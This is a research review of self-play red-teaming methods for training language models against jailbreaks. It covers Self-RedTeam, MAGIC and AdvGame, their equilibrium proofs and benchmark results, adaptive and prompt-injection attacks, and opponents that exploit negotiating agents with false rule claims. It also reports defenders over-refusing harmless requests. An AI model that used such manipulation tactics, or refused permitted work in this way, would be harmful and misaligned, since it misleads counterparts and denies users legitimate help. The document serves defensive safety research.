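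In the usual procedure, one team attacks a finished model and stores the prompts that worked, and another team trains the model to resist them. Jaques (2025) argued in a talk, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, that this procedure keeps finding the same few weaknesses and leaves the model open to new attacks. The alternative is to train the attacker and defender together. An attack then stops earning reward once the defender can resist it, so the attacker has to find another. Jaques expects the attacker to "eventually cover the entire space of attacks", but no proof supports this.

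There is some evidence that training the defender as well as the attacker makes attacks more varied. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and 86.3% of its prompts used the same tactic. When the defender learned too, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. But in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternated between training an attacker and a separate defender, and found that the variety of attacks tended to collapse. They warn that this may limit the defender's robustness to unfamiliar attacks. Two recent remedies didn't solve the problem.

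### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single language model as attacker and defender. One round goes like this:

1. Take a seed request. Half the seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. The others are harmless but similar in form, such as a request for a program that reads public government files.
2. Instruct the model to act as the attacker and rewrite the seed. It should make a harmful request look innocent, or a harmless one look suspicious, without changing what the request is for.
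3. Give the rewritten request to the same model, now acting as the defender. Each role can reason privately before it writes, and the other role never sees that reasoning.
4. Have a separate judge model, WildGuard, label whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
5. Reward both roles and update the shared weights.

The defender gains $r_{\text{harm}}$ for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains $r_{\text{refusal}}$ for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward from the game is the defender's with the sign reversed. With $r_{\text{harm}}=1$ and $r_{\text{refusal}}=0.5$, for example, the defender's rewards would be:

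| Request | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Without the refusal term, a defender could get the maximum score by refusing everything. The term makes the defender score 1 less for refusing a harmless request than for answering it properly, and it rewards the attacker for provoking such a refusal.

Two further rewards are not part of the zero-sum game. Both roles earn one for keeping to the required format, and the attacker earns the other if its rewriting keeps a harmful seed harmful or a harmless seed harmless. The defender also trains on seeds that the attacker has not rewritten. In the full version of the method, the model trains at the same time on 30,000 ordinary exchanges, with answers written by the original model, to keep it good at conversation.

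### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a simplified game. An attacker with policy $\pi_A$ sends a prompt $y_A$, and a defender with policy $\pi_D$ returns an answer $y_D$. The reward $r$ is −1 if the answer is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. A refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it earns 0. The attacker tries to lower the average reward, $V$, and the defender tries to raise it:

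$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D} V(\pi_A,\pi_D).$$

Liu and colleagues' theorem states that if $(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium, then $r(y_A,\pi_D^*(y_A))\ge 0$ for every prompt $y_A$. At such an equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely, including prompts that never came up in training.

The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt $y^0$.
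2. An attacker who always sends $y^0$ would hold the defender to −1. In equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching to that plan, so the equilibrium attacker must already hold the defender to −1.
3. A defender who refuses every prompt never gives an unsafe answer, so it would earn at least 0 against the equilibrium attacker.
4. The equilibrium defender could therefore gain by refusing everything. But in equilibrium no player can gain by changing alone, so the prompt $y^0$ cannot exist.

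### Is the always-refusing defender allowed?

Liu and colleagues say in an appendix that the theorem describes what an equilibrium would be like but doesn't guarantee that training reaches one, and that it covers only the zero-sum part of the reward. They treat the additional rewards as soft versions of rules about which policies each player may use. If the rules were strict, they say, the theorem would apply "verbatim" to the restricted game. With large but finite penalties, the solution should be close to that game's equilibrium.

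Under the rules, a valid defender "must not refuse benign queries", so the defender in step 3, which refuses everything, is not allowed. A player in equilibrium only has to do as well as the permitted alternatives, so a forbidden policy that would do better doesn't contradict the equilibrium. The proof therefore doesn't carry over unchanged.

The argument can be repaired by using a different defender in step 3, one that refuses every harmful request and gives a safe answer to every harmless one. But this requires a much stronger assumption. A program that refuses everything is easy to write, while the new defender has to recognise a harmful request in any disguise, which is the ability that the training is meant to produce. Such a defender exists if a policy can be any rule at all, but a neural network of a given size may not be able to implement it.

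The attacker in step 2 has a similar problem, because it always sends $y^0$, and a valid attacker must remain able to produce harmless prompts. The fix is to let the attacker send $y^0$ only when $y^0$ is a faithful rewrite of the seed. The guarantee then covers only prompts that are faithful rewrites of some seed, while real users can ask about anything.

The implemented reward, by contrast, only lowers the reward for refusing a harmless request. In the table above, that refusal still earns 0.5, so the original proof would work. This depends on $r_{\text{harm}}$ being larger than $r_{\text{refusal}}$. If $r_{\text{harm}}$ were 1 and $r_{\text{refusal}}$ were 1.5, refusing a harmless request would earn −0.5 and giving a harmful answer to it would earn +0.5, so a positive reward would no longer mean that the answer was safe.

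### Equilibrium and the judge

Nobody has shown that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues point out that almost all of the defender's answers to its own attacker were harmless by the end, but that attacker may have missed the prompts that work, as the early attackers of Go programs did. Their largest finished model still failed on more than a third of the adversarial prompts in one benchmark. At an equilibrium with a perfect judge, it would have failed on none. In the talk, Jaques also says the guarantee depends on reaching equilibrium, and describes the game as a step toward a provably safe model.

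The theorem also counts a response as safe whenever the judge labels it safe. If the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one, the attacker gets no reward for provoking it and the defender has no incentive to stop giving it. To check whether the model had merely learned to produce answers that WildGuard labels safe, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with another judge, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard. Adversarial prompts succeeded 44.1% of the time, compared with 48.9% after training with WildGuard itself and 86.4% before training. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on training and testing with the same judge, though the two judges may make some of the same mistakes.

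### Safe answers on average

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. The proof treats the defender's answer to a prompt as fixed, but language models usually draw their answers at random. For a random answer, the same argument shows only that the expected reward is at least 0.

A game with two prompts shows how a defender can be at a Nash equilibrium and still be unsafe on a prompt it never receives. Suppose the only safe answer to prompt A is a refusal, which earns 0, while a good answer to prompt B earns 1 and a harmful one earns −1. The attacker always sends A, and the defender always refuses it. If the defender received B, it would give the good answer half the time and the harmful one half the time, for an average of 0. This is a Nash equilibrium because the attacker gains nothing by switching to B, and the defender loses nothing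 by its plan for B while the attacker only sends A.

Wen and colleagues therefore use a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must play a best response to every prompt, even one the attacker never sends. Tossing a coin is not a best response to B, because the good answer alone earns more. They prove that if every prompt has a safe fallback answer, such as a refusal, with a reward of at least 0, then in this equilibrium every answer the defender has any chance of giving also earns at least 0, and so is safe.

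The proof first shows that the best possible answer to a prompt earns at least as much as the fallback, so its reward is at least 0. It then shows that a defender playing a best response never gives a worse answer, because moving probability from a worse answer to the best one would raise its average reward.

This closes the gap, but the result follows almost entirely from how the equilibrium is defined. If a defender always picks the highest-scoring answer, and a safe answer always scores higher than an unsafe one, the defender is safe. The proof never uses the attacker's half of the equilibrium. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding an exact equilibrium of this kind is generally intractable for language models. Their method, also called MAGIC, approximates one by alternately training an attacker and a separate defender, freezing one while the other trains. They conclude from tests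 between successive versions that the game settles into an equilibrium, but those tests covered only attackers from the same training run.

### The case for two models and two goals

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the game should not be zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the attacker succeeds whenever the defender fails, even if the defender has only answered a confusing prompt with gibberish. The attacker may then learn to provoke gibberish, which is easier than disguising a harmful request, and the defender gets little useful practice.

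In the AdvGame method, the attacker tries to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. It is rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful seed request, or when the defender deflects a harmless one by offering safe information on a related subject instead of a direct answer. A gibberish reply counts as neither, so the attacker gains nothing by provoking one.

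Giving up the zero-sum property matters less here than in the example of the guard and the thief, because the defender sees the prompt before it answers, whereas the guard had to choose a door before knowing where the thief would go. If the defender has a best answer to every prompt, its best strategy doesn't depend on the attacker's objective. Paulus and colleagues use this to show that their game has exactly one equilibrium.

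That equilibrium doesn't eliminate harmful answers, however. AdvGame penalises each model for moving away from its original version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that it keeps writing readable text. By a standard result, the best policy under such a penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $R$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Paulus and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. If the original model gave a harmful answer half the time, and that answer's reward is 1 lower than the safe answer's, the equilibrium defender gives it about once in 22,000 attempts. That is rare, but an attacker can try many times. Self-RedTeam's training includes a weaker penalty of the same kind, which its theorem leaves out.

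The calculation also assumes that the defender knows which seed the prompt came from, but a real defender sees only the rewritten text. If the same wording could come from a harmful or a harmless seed, the defender's best answer depends on how often the attacker sends each.

They also object to using one model for both roles. A model that writes harmful attacks when given the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a defender, because those instructions are a prompt that elicits harmful text. Opposite goals may also pull the shared weights in opposite directions, a concern that Wen and colleagues share. The attacker may also refuse to attack. Paulus and colleagues found that the ordinary version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, did refuse, so they used a copy whose tendency to refuse had been removed.

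Liu and colleagues chose a single model because it needs less memory and computation. They found it important to normalise the rewards separately for each role, so that one model could learn from opposite signals.

One variant of AdvGame comes close to testing these objections. It scores single answers much as Self-RedTeam does, but uses two models and a game that is not zero-sum. With a 7-billion-parameter model, adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a large collection of harmful and harmless requests, succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% under Self-RedTeam. The difference was smaller on HarmBench, another standard test, where the rates were 14.9% and 16.8%. The judge and the amount of computation also differed, so the changes to the game may not account for the whole improvement.

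### Results with 14 billion parameters

The largest model Liu and colleagues trained was Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters. The table compares the original model, a version trained on stored attacks, and Self-RedTeam. The last two received the same extra fine-tuning on ordinary exchanges.

| Measure | Original | Stored attacks | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts that succeed, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
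| Adversarial prompts that succeed, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Older jailbreak prompts that succeed | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Answers preferred to a reference model's | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |
| Prompts with all formatting instructions followed | 80.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% |

Training the attacker and defender together gave a clear advantage on WildJailbreak, a small one on HarmBench and none on the older prompts. The training seeds also came from WildJailbreak, though not from the adversarial part used in the test. Both kinds of training made the model worse at following formatting instructions.

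The extra fine-tuning reduced safety somewhat but preserved conversational quality. Without it, Self-RedTeam reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to 27.2%, but a judge preferred the model's answers to the reference answers only 21.0% of the time. A version without private reasoning or extra fine-tuning did well on both measures, with 30.8% attack success and a 37.7% preference rate. But on Llama 3.1, the version without private reasoning answered only 52.8% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, so the refusal penalty alone evidently doesn't always prevent excessive refusal.

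Self-RedTeam did worse in longer conversations. The success rate of a multi-turn adaptive attack against the 14-billion-parameter model fell only from 76% to 66%. The test used 50 harmful requests, so the difference is five requests and could be chance. The training game ends after one prompt and one answer, so a conversation gives the attacker options that the game doesn't include.

Wen and colleagues retested the same model with a different judge. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 58.3% of the time against the original model, 40.2% against Self-RedTeam and 7.6% against MAGIC. But MAGIC answered only 94.4% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 99.2% for Self-RedTeam, and a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's 31.0% of the time, compared with 42.5%.

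All three research groups can be compared on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, though each used its own judge. The figures are success rates on WildJailbreak.

| Tested by | Original | Self-RedTeam | The group's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% | – |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% (MAGIC) |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% (AdvGame) |

Self-RedTeam's improvement therefore also appears in other researchers' tests. The differences in the first column also show how much a success rate depends on the judge. AdvGame's low rate came with some excessive caution, especially on Llama 3.1, where the trained model complied with only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 98.8% for the original model.

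### How much does a learning attacker add?

Each group also trained a defender without a learning attacker. Liu and colleagues used stored prompts, while the other two used a fixed attacking model. The table shows success rates on WildJailbreak.

| Method | Attacker doesn't learn | Attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, 14 billion parameters | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| AdvGame, 7 billion parameters | 16.6% | 8.5% |
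| MAGIC, 7 billion parameters | 12.7% | 19.8% |

In two of the three comparisons, the learning attacker made the defender more robust. For MAGIC, it made the defender less robust but also less likely to refuse harmless requests. The defender answered 96.8% of suspicious-looking harmless requests, up from 91.6%, and 94.5% of plain ones, up from 81.2%. Since a model can always become safer by refusing more, neither MAGIC defender is simply better.

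Other details of AdvGame's training mattered more than the learning attacker. Its judge picks the better of two answers because language models score single answers inconsistently. When the judge scored answers separately, the attack success rate rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. AdvGame generates its training conversations with a running average of each model's recent weights. When Paulus and colleagues used the latest weights instead, the rate rose to 49.5%. They suggest that averaging keeps the models from overreacting to recent changes.

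### Tests by adaptive attackers

Most of these figures come from fixed collections of prompts, not from adaptive attacks like those that broke many image defences. Paulus and colleagues ran three adaptive attacks on the 7-billion-parameter models. The attacks succeeded 37.2%, 40.3% and 23.4% of the time against Self-RedTeam, and 7.2%, 10.0% and 25.3% of the time against AdvGame. The third attack produces unreadable text, which Paulus and colleagues had excluded from their threat model. Wen and colleagues tested models of the same size, and their strongest attack succeeded 66.9% of the time against Self-RedTeam and 54.7% against MAGIC.

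Larger tests have also found weaknesses in other defences. In October 2025, adaptive attackers defeated most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, as Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. In their own study, published in November 2026, the most robust model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It resisted 66% of attacks at the largest budget, with the protections outside the model switched off.

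Both tests included prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame instead address the threat of a user who asks for something harmful. Kurakin and colleagues mention GPT-Red, a 2026 system that applies self-play to prompt injection.

### Agents that accept a losing bargain

An opponent can also exploit a language model without asking it for anything harmful. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had models bargain, bid in auctions, trade and contribute to a shared project. These games need no judge, because the rules determine what each side earns.

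In the bargaining game, two players have up to ten turns to agree on how to divide 100 points. Each has a cost of 30, so an agreement leaves a total gain of 40. If they don't agree, both get zero. Both players can gain from a deal, so the game is not zero-sum, but each can still guarantee itself at least zero, whatever the other says or does, by rejecting every offer below 30.

The researchers kept each model fixed and searched for instructions with which another language model could exploit it. The search repeatedly varied the opponent's instructions and kept the versions that earned the most. It used no list of known attacks and no feedback other than these earnings. The table shows average gains, with each figure in the first two columns averaged over 20 episodes. The last column is for models with added rules, described below.

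| Model | Opponent's gain before search | Opponent's gain after search | Model's gain after search | Model's gain with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

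Before the search, the two sides shared the gain almost equally. Afterwards, all six models lost points on average, although they could have walked away with zero. GPT-OSS-120B typically accepted 5 points to cover a cost of 30. GPT-5.2 seems to have done better than most, since its opponent gained the least, but it probably still lost about 20 points per deal. The two sides' gains add up to only 26 points instead of 40, which suggests that they reached a deal in about 13 of the 20 episodes.

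The opponents mostly used ordinary negotiating tactics, such as urgency and invented constraints, and false claims about the rules. One told the model that a player's gain was the total minus its share, so an offer of 25 was really worth 75. Such a claim doesn't change the payoffs, and a player following the simple rule would ignore it. A filter for harmful content would probably let it through.

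The opponents also gained in the other three games. In the auction, where the item was worth 30 to both bidders, some opponents won it for less than 5. In the trading and shared-project games, many models again ended up with less than they could have guaranteed themselves.

To harden the models, Wang and colleagues gave each one a record of its worst episodes and asked it to write a short list of lessons, which they added to its instructions. All six models then made a profit in the bargaining game, but they faced the same opponent that had produced those episodes, so they were tested on the attacks they had trained on. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that most hardened models also withstood a new search for an opponent, though a minority needed further rounds of training.
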